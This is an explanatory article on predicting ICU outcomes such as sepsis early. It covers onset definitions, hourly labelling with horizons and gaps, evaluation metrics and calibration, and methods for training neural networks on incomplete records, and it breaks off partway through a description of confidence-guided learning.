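# Predicting ICU patient outcomes early: how timeliness trades against accuracy

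## Predicting an outcome while the ICU stay is still going on

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose vital organs are failing or may soon fail. Early outcome prediction in the ICU means using a patient's record so far to estimate whether the patient will develop sepsis (organ failure triggered by an infection), suffer circulatory collapse, or die. Software can repeat the estimate every hour and express it as a risk score between 0 and 1. Each score is provisional because the next hour's data may change it. An estimate at hour 10 of a stay leaves more time for treatment than one at hour 40, but it uses 30 fewer hours of data.

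### What an ICU record contains

Bedside monitors measure heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen saturation continuously, and the electronic record stores a value every few minutes or every hour. Blood tests are much less frequent. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the records assembled for the PhysioNet Challenge 2019, an international competition in sepsis prediction. In these records, most vital signs have a new value each hour, while most laboratory tests have about one a day. The organisers condensed each hour into one row of 40 variables (eight vital signs, 26 laboratory values and six facts about the patient, such as age) and deliberately left gaps and errors in place. The collection covers more than 2.5 million patient-hours, enough for more than 100 million values, but contains only about 15 million.

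The gaps between measurements are also irregular. Sun, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Continuous Diagnosis and Prognosis by Controlling the Update Process* that staff order tests when a patient's condition calls for them, so two measurements of the same thing may be several hours or several days apart. A blood test may be missing simply because staff weren't worried about the patient.

Most research draws on a handful of public collections of anonymised records:

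- MIMIC-IV comes from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center; version 3.1, the one behind *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, covers 2008 to 2022.
- The eICU database holds about 200,000 stays from 2014 and 2015 at some 200 hospitals across the United States.
- HiRID holds about 34,000 admissions to intensive care in Bern, Switzerland, with bedside measurements as often as every two minutes.
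- The PhysioNet 2019 collection holds over 60,000 patients from three American hospital systems, about 40,000 of them public.

One of the three PhysioNet hospital systems is the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's data. Good results on both datasets are therefore weaker evidence that a model works across hospitals than good results on two datasets with no hospital in common.

### Sepsis, the SOFA score and two invented patients

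Much of this research concerns sepsis, whose onset is hard to time. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) call sepsis a clinical diagnosis that no single biomarker should rule in or out. Researchers who need a definition that a computer can apply mostly use Sepsis-3, a 2016 consensus definition that combines infection with a worsening Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. *An exploratory study evaluating the predictive capacity of the CALLY index* gives the working criterion as a rise of at least two points.

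SOFA assigns 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems: lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain. Higher scores mean worse organ function, up to a maximum of 24. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) recall in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that its designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict anything. The 2025 revision keeps the six systems and the 0-to-4 grades but moves several thresholds and counts newer forms of organ support. Because the Sepsis-3 criterion depends on the score, switching versions can change which patients count as septic, and when. Lobo and colleagues advise researchers to compute both versions during the transition.

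Two invented patients show what this looks like in a record. Hours count from admission to the ICU.

**Patient A** is an invented example. At hour 44, staff order blood cultures, a test that tries to grow bacteria from the blood. At hour 45, they start antibiotics. At hour 48, the patient's SOFA score has risen by two points.

**Patient B (invented).** This patient never develops sepsis and leaves the ICU at hour 72.

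The database later shows that A was a sepsis case and B was not, but nobody knew this at hour 40. Even in hindsight, the hour when A's sepsis began is debatable because published rules for onset differ.

### Why one label at discharge is not enough

The easiest way to build a prediction model is to give each stay one label (septic or not, died or survived) and train on complete records. Such a model can help compare hospitals or audit past care, but it comes too late to help at the bedside, because a patient's label becomes certain only after the hours in which treatment could have changed it.

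A patient's condition also changes during the stay, and the signs of disease change with it. Sun and colleagues compared patients who later developed sepsis with those who did not. The average breathing rates of the two groups differed by 1 breath per minute between 48 and 40 hours before onset, and by 7 in the last six hours. Creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, differed at every stage, probably because people with existing kidney disease are more prone to sepsis. Some evidence is therefore present from admission, while other evidence barely appears until shortly before the event. Staff have to decide hour after hour whether to draw blood, start a drug or call a senior colleague, and they can't make any of those decisions from a prediction about the stay as a whole.

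Waiting therefore buys evidence and costs time. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, write this as the sum of two costs. If *ŷ* is the predicted class, *y* the true one and *t* the time of the decision, then

total cost = *C*ₘ(*ŷ* | *y*) + *C*_d(*t*)

where *C*ₘ is the cost of a wrong answer and *C*_d the cost of delay, which normally grows with *t*. Suppose an error costs 1 unit and each hour of waiting costs 0.02. Five more hours of observation then cost 0.10, and they are worth having only if they cut the probability of error by more than 10 percentage points. The best moment is easy to find once the whole series is available. During the stay a model has to guess whether the coming hours will be informative enough to pay for themselves.

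### What an hour of delay costs in sepsis

The formula needs an estimate of the harm from each hour of delay, and papers on sepsis prediction often quote one. Sun and colleagues give a 4–8% increase in mortality for each hour of delayed treatment and compare this with their own method's gain of 0.972 hours at equal accuracy. Reyna and colleagues cite 3.6–9.9% per hour for septic shock, the form of sepsis in which blood pressure falls too low. Both papers take these ranges from other work. Older studies made such numbers familiar. According to *The early antibiotic therapy in septic patients*, Kumar and colleagues found that survival fell by 7.6% with each hour without antibiotics. Ferrer and colleagues, who studied 17,990 treated patients, found that the probability of death rose from 24.6% to 33.1% as the delay grew from under one hour to over six.

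Later work mostly points to a smaller effect. Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, analysed 49,331 emergency patients at 149 hospitals in New York State. Each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. Odds are the chance of death divided by the chance of survival, so a 4% increase would raise this group's death rate from 22.8% to about 23.5%. The association looked stronger in patients who needed drugs to maintain their blood pressure. The same state rules also required intravenous fluids, but how soon patients received them showed no clear link with survival.

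*Adverse effects of delayed antimicrobial treatment and surgical source control*, a German analysis of 4,792 ICU patients, estimated that 28-day mortality rose by about 0.4 percentage points per hour of delay. When the analysis grouped patients by delay, those who waited one to three hours or three to six hours did not fare significantly worse than those treated within one hour, but those who waited more than six hours did. The multicentre cohort in *Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis* showed no association between hours of delay and death.

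All of these studies are observational, and doctors do not choose at random when to treat. They treat the obviously sick quickly, which makes early treatment look worse than it is. They take longer to treat puzzling cases, and because these patients may die for reasons that have little to do with the delay, delay can also look more harmful than it is. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, which covers 15,317 patients, gives an idea of how much such differences matter. Of those who received antibiotics within an hour, 35.9% died, compared with 47.4% of the rest. After adjustment for severity of illness and other differences, the early group's hazard of death was only about 6% lower. Seymour and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain away their own result if it were at least twice as common among patients treated an hour later and multiplied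 the odds of death by more than 1.35, and such a factor is plausible.

There is little randomised evidence on when to give antibiotics. Two trials have compared earlier with later antibiotics, and neither found fewer deaths with earlier treatment, though most of their patients were not in shock and the difference in timing between the two arms was well under three hours. SCCM still recommends antibiotics ideally within one hour for septic shock and for probable sepsis. For possible sepsis without shock, it suggests a rapid investigation first, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. It rates the certainty of the evidence for each of these recommendations as very low. The three-hour allowance trades speed for accuracy, because roughly 10% to 30% of patients who start treatment for sepsis turn out to have something else, and unnecessary antibiotics cause side effects and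 bacterial resistance.

These figures are also hard to apply to prediction because such studies generally start the clock when sepsis has begun or staff have recognised it. A model that raises its score six hours before onset does so when the patient may show no sign of infection at all. Comparing antibiotics given at hour one with those given at hour three cannot show whether they help that early. Multiplying a model's lead time by a mortality rate per hour therefore gives a number of lives saved that no study has observed.

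### Three different tasks

"Early prediction" covers several computational problems, and results from one do not carry over to another.

In whole-series classification the model receives the complete record and returns one class. It would classify patient A at discharge.

Early classification also returns one class, but it does so before the series is complete, and the method must determine when. In Renault and colleagues' scheme, the system either keeps observing or commits to a class at each step, and committing ends the process. For patient A, it might wait until hour 41, output "sepsis" and stop. It could not change that output if new results at hour 42 pointed away from sepsis.

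Continuous classification produces an answer at every time point. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *C3TS*, define it for a series *x*₁, …, *x*_T whose class *C* becomes known only at the final time *T*. The model *f* classifies every initial stretch of the series, and training minimises the sum of its errors:

Σₜ *L*(*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), *C*), for *t* = 1 to *T*

where *L* measures how far each answer is from the truth. Under this definition every hour of patient A's stay has the correct answer "sepsis", hour 2 included.

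Early event prediction is also made every hour, but it predicts only whether the event will begin within a fixed horizon, such as the next six hours. Patient A's correct answer at hour 2 is now "no", and it changes to "yes" only shortly before onset. Patient B's is "no" for all 72 hours. This version suits the decisions staff face, because a positive answer implies that they should act soon. The PhysioNet Challenge is close to it, with one yes-or-no prediction per hour and the highest reward for a warning six hours before onset.

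In their experiments on controlling a network's updates, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network on full-length records. It classified full-length records with 92% accuracy for sepsis, 97% for death from COVID-19 and 88% for a set of eight diseases. When they applied the same network continuously to records still in progress, accuracy fell by more than 15%.

### How to read the accuracy figures

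A rule that never predicts sepsis would also be right 92% of the time on a test set with the same mix as that experiment's sepsis data, which contained 2,359 septic patients among 30,336. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is therefore not very informative when the event is rare. Other measures use a table of counts, such as the invented one below, which covers 10,000 patient-hours.

| | Event follows within the horizon | No event follows | Total |
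|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts the event | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Model predicts no event | 140 | 9,160 | 9,300 |
| Total | 280 | 9,720 | 10,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of hours that are followed by the event (280 of 10,000, or 2.8%). *Sensitivity*, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of those hours that the model flags (140 of 280, or 50%). *Precision* is the share of positive predictions that are correct (140 of 700, or 20%). Accuracy is 93%, lower than the 97.2% that a model would get by never predicting the event.

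Precision depends heavily on prevalence. In a unit where the event follows 10% of hours, the same model, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, would have a precision of about 49% instead of 20%. Prevalence in turn depends on whether one counts stays or hours. In the MIMIC-IV data used in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (Sadanandan, 2026), 48% of stays included a deterioration (death, or the start of mechanical ventilation or of drugs to raise blood pressure), but only 2.8% of hourly labels were positive, even with a 24-hour horizon.

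The counts in such a table also depend on the threshold above which a score becomes a "yes". A lower threshold catches more events but usually produces more false positives. Two common measures summarise performance across all thresholds. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive hour has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The *AUPRC* (area under the precision–recall curve) is, roughly, the average precision as sensitivity runs from 0 to 100%. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so a value that is poor for a common event can be good for a rare one.

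Sadanandan's best model reached an AUROC of 0.79 and an AUPRC of 0.19. The first figure sounds respectable. The second is nearly seven times the 0.028 of guessing, but it still means that most positive predictions are false at most useful thresholds. The two measures can also respond very differently to the same improvement: adding radiology reports to the model's inputs raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.79, and AUPRC from 0.14 to 0.19, a gain of 39%. (The paper counts 5.7 million hourly samples, more than its 74,822 stays could yield under its own sampling rule, so the exact decimals deserve little weight.)

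Neither AUROC nor AUPRC measures *calibration*, which means that among all hours with a score of 0.2, the event follows about 20%. Both depend only on the order of the scores, so halving a set of well-calibrated scores would ruin the calibration without changing either measure. The Brier score does take calibration into account. It is the average squared difference between the score and what happened (1 for an event, 0 for none), so lower is better. Sadanandan reports a Brier score of 0.076, which is much worse than the roughly 0.027 a model would get by giving every hour a score of 0.028, even though that model could not tell patients apart. The likely reason is that the training method pushed scores upward by giving extra weight to the rare positive hours. Such a model can still rank patients for attention, but a doctor who read its score of 0.3 as a 30% risk would be badly misled.

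## Defining the event and labelling every hour

Measures such as precision and AUROC require a correct label for every patient-hour, but ICU records don't contain these labels. Researchers assign them afterwards, using rules they choose for what counts as the event, when it began, how far ahead the model should predict and which hours to exclude. Changing these rules can alter measured accuracy more than replacing the model does.

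### Choosing the event

Death is the easiest event to assign a time to. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a systematic review, notes that in-hospital death rates differ between hospitals while the definition typically does not. But a forecast of death does not indicate a particular treatment, and some deaths follow a decision to stop treatment. *Actionwave* (Peng, Hobley and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 20 prediction tasks from intensive care, surgery and emergency departments. It includes death within 24 hours to test how well a model grades severity, not as a rule for paging staff on its own.

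Other events depend on a measurement crossing a limit. Definitions of circulatory failure usually start from low blood pressure and often add a raised lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply. In the benchmark's surgical task, low blood pressure begins when mean arterial pressure stays below 65 mmHg for at least two minutes after five stable minutes at or above that level. The onset is accurate to the minute only because a sensor measures pressure throughout. If the definition requires a lactate result, the event can't be labelled as starting until somebody draws blood. Drugs that raise blood pressure can also keep a patient whose circulation is failing above the limit.

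Treatments also have clear timestamps. The start of mechanical ventilation, for example, marks a point at which staff judged that the patient needed help with breathing. A label based on treatment therefore depends on local practice as well as the patient's condition. If one hospital intubates earlier than another, two identical patients can get different labels. A patient who needed a ventilator but never got one also counts as negative. The benchmark's intensive-care task for circulatory deterioration also uses a treatment as the event, namely a new vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) within six hours in a patient not already receiving one.

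Definitions of sepsis combine measurements with treatment decisions, which is one reason they vary so much between studies. A broad definition yields more positive cases to train on, but according to the review, the added patients may be less ill and harder to distinguish from other ICU patients.

### Fixing the onset of sepsis

Sepsis-3 requires an infection and a rise in the SOFA score, but it doesn't fix the hour of onset. Researchers have used the SOFA rise, the first suspicion of infection, or whichever came first. The PhysioNet Challenge used the earlier of the two. As Reyna and colleagues describe it, the rule works like this:

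1. **Suspicion of infection.** The patient must have both a blood culture and intravenous antibiotics. If the culture came first, the antibiotic order must follow within 72 hours. If antibiotics came first, the culture must follow within 24 hours. The earlier of the two is the time of suspicion, and the antibiotics must continue for at least 72 hours.
2. **Organ failure.** The SOFA score must rise by two points within a 24-hour period.
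3. **Onset.** Sepsis begins at the earlier of these two times, as long as the organ failure came no more than 24 hours before the suspicion or 12 hours after it.

The 72-hour condition excludes patients whose doctors soon dropped the suspicion. It also makes the label depend on treatment decisions up to three days later, so no bedside system could apply the rule in real time. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) still uses a close variant of the rule.

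Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, instead put the onset at the SOFA rise, which can occur from 48 hours before suspected infection to 24 hours after it. Their data on 40,132 admissions to Berlin ICUs had no culture results, so they inferred suspicion from antibiotics given at least once every 24 hours for three days or more.

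Suppose patient A's antibiotics continue for three days. Staff ordered the cultures at hour 44 and the SOFA score rose at hour 48, so the PhysioNet rule sets the onset at hour 44 and the Berlin rule sets it at hour 48.

Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, measured how much such differences matter. They trained the same three kinds of model on MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston data, under each reading of onset. The number of sepsis admissions ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on the definition. With a six-hour horizon the AUROCs were:

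| Onset | Decision trees (boosted) | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA rise | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Suspicion of infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Earlier of the two | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

The weakest model scores 0.844 under the easiest definition, which is higher than the strongest model's 0.829 under the hardest. If these two figures appeared in separate papers, a reader comparing them would pick the weaker model.

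Much of the gap came from the choice of patients. Cohen and colleagues excluded anyone whose sepsis began within four hours of ICU admission, and the earlier-of-two rule excluded more patients because it dates onset earlier. When they applied the strictest exclusions to all three definitions, the neural network still scored higher under the suspicion rule than under the earlier-of-two rule, but the difference shrank from 0.063 to 0.012. They consider the SOFA rise the most clinically meaningful onset, because sepsis is by definition organ dysfunction, and warn that a high AUROC is not a reason to choose a definition.

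Exclusions like this one can remove most of the cases. In *UnfoldML* (2022), which also used MIMIC-III, 88.1% of sepsis onsets fell within six hours of ICU admission. After the study dropped these patients and all stays shorter than six hours, 2,370 of the 20,009 septic patients remained. The exclusion is reasonable because nobody can predict an event that began before the data did. But the resulting accuracy figures are for the minority who become septic later in their stay, and readers can infer little from them about patients who arrive already septic.

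The choice of definition also affects the measured accuracy of commercial software. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) ran version 2 of Epic's widely used sepsis model silently on 198,494 hospital visits, most of them to emergency departments. It scored the model against three definitions: Sepsis-3, which 2.9% of visits met; SEP-1, used for US hospital quality reporting (1.2%); and the Adult Sepsis Event, used for public health surveillance (2.0%). AUROC was 0.94 for SEP-1, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event. AUPRC was highest for Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model and the one with the most cases. For predicting Sepsis-3 within eight hours, AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in the ICU, so a hospital-wide figure can overstate how well a model performs in intensive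 care.

### From an onset to hourly labels

Once the onset is fixed, each hour *t* gets a label that depends on the prediction horizon *h*:

*y*(*t*) = 1 if the event begins in (*t*, *t* + *h*], otherwise 0

The interval excludes *t* itself and includes *t* + *h*. With *h* = 6, the label at hour 38 is 1 if the event begins at any time after hour 38, up to and including hour 44. The model's risk score estimates the probability that the label is 1, which Yèche, Burger and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction*, write as

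*F*(*h* | **X**ₜ) = *P*(*T*ₑ ≤ *t* + *h* | **X**ₜ)

where **X**ₜ is the record up to hour *t* and *T*ₑ is the time of the next event.

The two onset rules give patient A these labels:

| | Onset at hour 44 | Onset at hour 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive hours, 6-hour horizon | 38 to 43 | 42 to 47 |
| Positive hours, 12-hour horizon | 32 to 43 | 36 to 47 |
| Alarm at hour 40, 6-hour horizon | correct, 4 hours ahead | false alarm |
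| Hours 44 to 47 | sepsis already under way | positive |

With a six-hour horizon, an alarm at hour 40 raises the model's precision under the PhysioNet onset and lowers it under the Berlin onset. If A really became septic at hour 48, the alarm came eight hours ahead and counts as false only because it came two hours before the six-hour window opened.

As the last row shows, the later onset makes hours 44 to 47 positive training examples of "sepsis is coming", although the record already contains a blood culture and, from hour 45, antibiotics. A model given these orders can learn to recognise that staff already suspect an infection.

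The choice of onset matters less with a longer horizon or a graded score. In the PhysioNet Challenge, positive predictions earned credit from 12 hours before onset to three hours after it, so an alarm at hour 40 would have earned some credit under either onset. Some training methods also smooth the labels to make the boundary less abrupt.

### Would clinicians wait for the onset?

An exact onset time is of limited use if doctors would have wanted to act long before it. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 153 clinicians at three large, geographically diverse medical centres about vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

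For a patient with an onset at hour 48, that average corresponds to antibiotics at hour 41. A six-hour label turns positive at hour 42, so even a model that reproduced every label would prompt treatment an hour later than these clinicians wanted, and training would penalise it for a high score at hour 41. If the onset moves to hour 44, the clinicians' preferred time stays at hour 41, but the six-hour label turns positive at hour 38, three hours before it. An earlier onset or a longer horizon can therefore bring the prompt forward, but the label would still mark when a score changed or an order appeared, not when treatment was justified. Weissman and colleagues conclude that models should predict outcomes aligned with bedside decisions.

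With only eight cases, the average may not carry over to other patients. All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey can't show how often the same clinicians would have treated patients without it. Reading a vignette is also easier than noticing the same facts during a busy shift.

Hospital records provide similar evidence. *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (2026) checked treatment in MIMIC-IV against guideline rules and found that patients received antibiotics before the recorded onset in a substantial proportion of episodes. Only 13% of episodes met the study's one-hour antibiotic target, partly because the window started at onset, so earlier treatment counted as a failure. The study's clinical advisers explained that staff usually suspect sepsis before such patients reach the ICU, and often treat it at that point.

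*Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence for SOFA-based onset, which exactly matched the onset annotated by clinicians in six of nine case reports, with a mean error of about 3.4 hours. This is compatible with the vignette study, because clinicians may agree in retrospect that sepsis began when the organs started to fail and still want to give antibiotics before that happens.

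One alternative is to make the treatment itself the event. *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* describes a model for predicting, four hours ahead, the attending physician's decision to start antibiotics. Staff recognise this event, but the label also includes every unnecessary or late course of antibiotics. Labelling when treatment *should* have started would require experts to review each case, which is hard for tens of thousands of stays.

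### How far ahead to look

The horizon should leave enough time for the response the alarm is meant to trigger. Checking on a patient takes minutes, while a blood test and a decision about antibiotics can take hours. A longer horizon also makes positive labels less rare. Patient A has six positive hours with a six-hour horizon and 12 with a 12-hour one. But the added hours are further from the event, when the signs may be weak or absent, and a warning that something may happen in the next 24 hours gives staff less reason to act now. According to *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, a narrative review, sepsis models commonly make predictions four to 12 hours ahead, and their performance declines beyond 24 hours.

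A horizon sets the longest warning that counts as correct, but no minimum. If A's onset is at hour 48, a model that first raises its score at hour 47 has still made a correct prediction. To require more notice, researchers can insert a gap *g* between the prediction and the period in which the event must begin:

*y*(*t*) = 1 if the event begins in (*t* + *g*, *t* + *g* + *h*], otherwise 0

With a two-hour gap and a six-hour horizon, A's positive hours become 40 to 45.

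One would expect accuracy to fall as the gap grows. Peng and colleagues tested this in their benchmark, with bedside waveforms, such as the electrocardiogram, as input. For each task, they fixed the input length and the horizon and varied only the gap.

| Event | Setting | AUROC at each gap |
|---|---|---|
| Death | ICU | 0.545 at 3 hours, 0.539 at 12, 0.537 at 24 |
| Moderate or severe kidney injury | ICU | 0.686 at 3 hours, 0.697 at 6, 0.685 at 12 |
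| Sepsis-3 onset | ICU | 0.619 at 4 hours, 0.629 at 6 |
| Low blood pressure | Surgery | 0.791 at 5 minutes, 0.611 at 60, 0.650 at 75 |
| Joint rise in heart rate and blood pressure | Surgery | 0.603 at 45 minutes, 0.750 at 75 |
| Vital signs crossing a danger limit | Emergency | 0.647 with no gap, 0.629 at 10 minutes, 0.626 at 30 |

Accuracy falls most clearly with a longer gap for low blood pressure during surgery, with a steep drop over the first hour. The joint rise in heart rate and blood pressure shows the opposite pattern and is much easier to predict 75 minutes ahead than 45. For kidney injury and sepsis, the changes are only about 0.01, too small to favour one gap over another. The figures for death are so close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing, that we can learn little from them about warning time. Models that also use laboratory results and other parts of the record might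 give different results.

Accuracy can rise with a longer gap because the prediction task changes. A later outcome window contains different events, and only patients with enough follow-up can receive a negative label. Peng and colleagues kept the same patients in the training and test groups, but the eligible hours and the prevalence could still change. During surgery, a later window may also fall in a different phase of the operation, which is how they interpret the rebound at 75 minutes. For kidney injury, the recorded onset can also lag behind the injury because the criteria rely on creatinine and urine output over time.

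AUPRC and AUROC can move in opposite directions as the gap lengthens. For kidney injury, AUPRC fell from 0.151 at three hours to 0.140 at six and 0.120 at 12, although AUROC was highest at six. In an emergency-department task that predicted severe anaemia from a pending blood test, AUPRC rose from 0.047 with no gap to 0.200 with a 60-minute gap, while AUROC fell from 0.556 to 0.544. A change in prevalence could produce this combination without any improvement in the model. A hospital that needs an hour's notice should therefore compare models at a one-hour gap, on the same patients, rather than infer their performance from results at five minutes.

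### Hours during the event

Yèche and colleagues exclude hours within an event from both training and prediction, because there is nothing left to warn about once the event has begun. If those hours were labelled positive, the model could score well by recognising patients who are already in shock. If they were labelled negative, it would learn to associate shock with low risk.

Do and colleagues evaluate sepsis predictions only in the hours before onset. Circulatory failure can end and return, so the hours between failures are also usable. Suppose a patient's circulation fails from hour 10 to hour 14 and again at hour 30. The usable hours are 0 to 9 and 14 to 29. With a six-hour horizon, hours 4 to 9 and 24 to 29 are labelled positive. When Yèche and colleagues split such stays into separate episodes, they keep the full history as input, because an earlier failure may help predict the next.

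Defining an event requires a rule for when it ends. If blood pressure recovers for five minutes and falls again, a rule that ends the event at any recovery counts two events, while a rule that requires a longer recovery counts one. The first rule appears to give more chances to warn staff, but the second warning is of little use while they are still treating the first episode.

### Stays that end without the event

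Patient B leaves the ICU at hour 72 without sepsis. A six-hour window starting at hour 66 ends at discharge, so the label for hour 66 is certainly 0. A window starting at hour 70 runs to hour 76, and the ICU record doesn't cover the last four hours. Statisticians call such an observation *right-censored* because follow-up stopped before the event could be seen or ruled out.

The simplest treatment is to label these hours 0. Do and colleagues label every hour of patients without sepsis as negative, up to discharge or seven days after admission. This is reasonable for someone who goes home well, but less so for someone transferred to another hospital while getting worse. Peng and colleagues assign a negative label only when there is enough follow-up to establish that the event did not occur. Under that approach, B's hours from 67 onwards have no label. This excludes the hours just before discharge,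 which are useful examples of patients who have recovered.

Whether the data are censored depends on what the model predicts. *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*, a pair of studies from University Hospitals Leuven, argues that in-hospital outcomes are not censored, because hospitals record patients continuously until they leave or die. The studies predicted bloodstream infections from central lines (catheters placed in large veins) over the next seven days. Of 30,862 catheter episodes, 970 ended in such an infection, 1,466 in death and 28,426 in discharge. If the question is whether an infection will begin in this hospital within seven days, the answer is known to be no for a patient who goes home uninfected on day three. Discharge and death are *competing events*, because either one makes a later infection in the hospital impossible.

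Standard survival models ignore competing events such as discharge and death. They treat a discharged patient as someone who left the study but remained at the same risk as similar patients still in hospital. In the random-forest half of *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*, these models predicted 1.2 to 1.6 times as many infections as occurred. Models with a yes-or-no label performed about as well as those that represented discharge and death explicitly, with an AUROC of 0.74 when the catheter was inserted. The yes-or-no label is therefore defensible when predicting events during the stay. Fewer windows run past discharge with a six-hour horizon than with a seven-day one, so the error from ignoring competing events should usually be smaller.

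Death makes a label of 0 harder to interpret. A patient who dies at hour 50 without meeting the criteria for sepsis is labelled 0 for every hour until death. A low sepsis score is correct for this patient, but a nurse would be wrong to take it to mean that the patient is safe.

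## Training a model on incomplete records

Once every hour has a label, each stay provides many training examples, such as the record up to hour 10 and the record up to hour 11. Researchers can instead train only on complete stays and apply the model to a new patient's record so far, but this tends to work badly.

### Why whole-stay models fail early

Most training methods assume that the data a model is used on have the same distribution as its training data, meaning that each combination of values is about equally common in both. ICU records break this assumption because they change during a patient's stay. Sun and colleagues found that the blood pressure of 2,000 sepsis patients had different distributions in the early, middle and late stages.

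The clearest signs also tend to come last. Blood pressure, for example, drops sharply just before septic shock. A network trained on complete records can recognise many septic patients by that drop alone, so it learns little about fainter early signs. At hour 10, when nobody's blood pressure has dropped yet, the network detects no sign of sepsis even in patients who will develop it.

The 2022 experiment in which accuracy fell by more than 15% is an early measurement of this problem. Sun and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which reads a record in time order and keeps a running memory of it. To allow for uneven gaps between measurements, their version multiplies the short-term part of the memory by 1/ln(*e* + Δ) after a gap of length Δ, so a gap of 10 time units leaves 39% of it. This adjustment could not make up for training only on complete records. They report the loss as a single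 figure, so we can't tell how much of it came from the first hours.

### Restricted updates

The obvious fix is to train the network on partial records, but if it learns the stages one after another, training on later records changes parameters (its adjustable numbers) that its answers on earlier ones depended on. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Training too long on one stage can also make the network fit patterns peculiar to that stage and do worse on the others. Sun and colleagues designed a "restricted update" method to limit both problems.

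One part of the method protects the parameters that matter for earlier stages. It adds a penalty to the usual loss *L*, the number that training tries to minimise:

*L*(θ) + λ Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ,old is its value before the new stage, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *F*ᵢ measures how strongly the predictions on stages already learned depend on that parameter, and is calculated as the average squared gradient of their log-probability. With λ = 1, moving a parameter by 0.1 from its old value adds 0.1 to the penalty if *F*ᵢ is 10, but 0.001 if *F*ᵢ is 0.1. The network therefore adapts to late records mainly by changing parameters that hardly affect its predictions on early records.

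The other part deals with conflicting gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training steps the opposite way. If the gradients for an early stage and a late stage point in broadly opposite directions, a step that helps on late records hurts on early ones. Earlier work on continual learning avoided this by requiring

⟨*g*_new, *g*_old⟩ ≥ 0

where the brackets denote the dot product, which is negative when two directions conflict. Suppose *g*_old is (1, 0) and *g*_new is (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so the method replaces *g*_new with the nearest direction that does not conflict, (0, 2). Sun and colleagues avoid solving this problem exactly at every step. They keep a running gradient estimate that carries information from earlier stages into each update.

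The gradient mechanism and the protection of old parameters both appear to matter. At the fifth of ten time steps, the full method reached an AUROC of 0.812 for sepsis, compared with 0.750 without the gradient mechanism and 0.743 without the protection. Learning later stages raised performance on earlier ones by 0.030 with the full method but lowered it by more than 0.10 when either part was missing.

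The comparison with other methods is less impressive. All of them used the same base network:

| AUROC for sepsis, by share of the record seen | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on every stage | 0.576 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.827 |
| Best existing alternative at that point | 0.684 | 0.733 | 0.834 | 0.866 |
| Restricted updates | 0.690 | 0.734 | 0.835 | 0.872 |

Restricted updates beat ordinary training by 0.114 when only a tenth of the record was available. But existing methods for avoiding forgetting came within 0.006 of restricted updates at that point, well inside the reported spread of ±0.032. Sun and colleagues report a 2.2% gain over the best baseline in the first half of the record, but their table shows an average gain of about 0.005. These results are therefore not enough to support the claim that the method predicts outcomes almost an hour earlier at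 equal accuracy.

The headline accuracy is also hard to interpret. The abstract gives an average of 90% for sepsis, but the detailed tables use "accuracy" to mean AUROC, and their ten sepsis values average 0.82 and peak at 0.872. These values show that the network did learn to tell patients apart, since never predicting sepsis would score only 0.5. The 90% may come from a transformer, a different type of network, which reached 0.903 with the same method. If the 90% were instead the share of correct answers, it would be worse than the 92% from never predicting sepsis, and the paper describes no resampling that would change the mix of patients.

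Also, 10% of the record is hour 7 for a patient who stays 70 hours and hour 20 for one who stays 200. Clinicians don't know the length of a stay in advance, so they can't tell when they have reached 10% of the record, and the table can't show how well the method works at a fixed time such as hour 7.

In *C3TS*, Sun and colleagues tried another way to train in stages, which they call confidence-guided learning. It works as follows:

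1. Split every series into all its initial stretches and train a trial copy of the network on them.
2. Use the trial network to rate its uncertainty about each stretch, and sort the stretches into groups from least to most uncertain.
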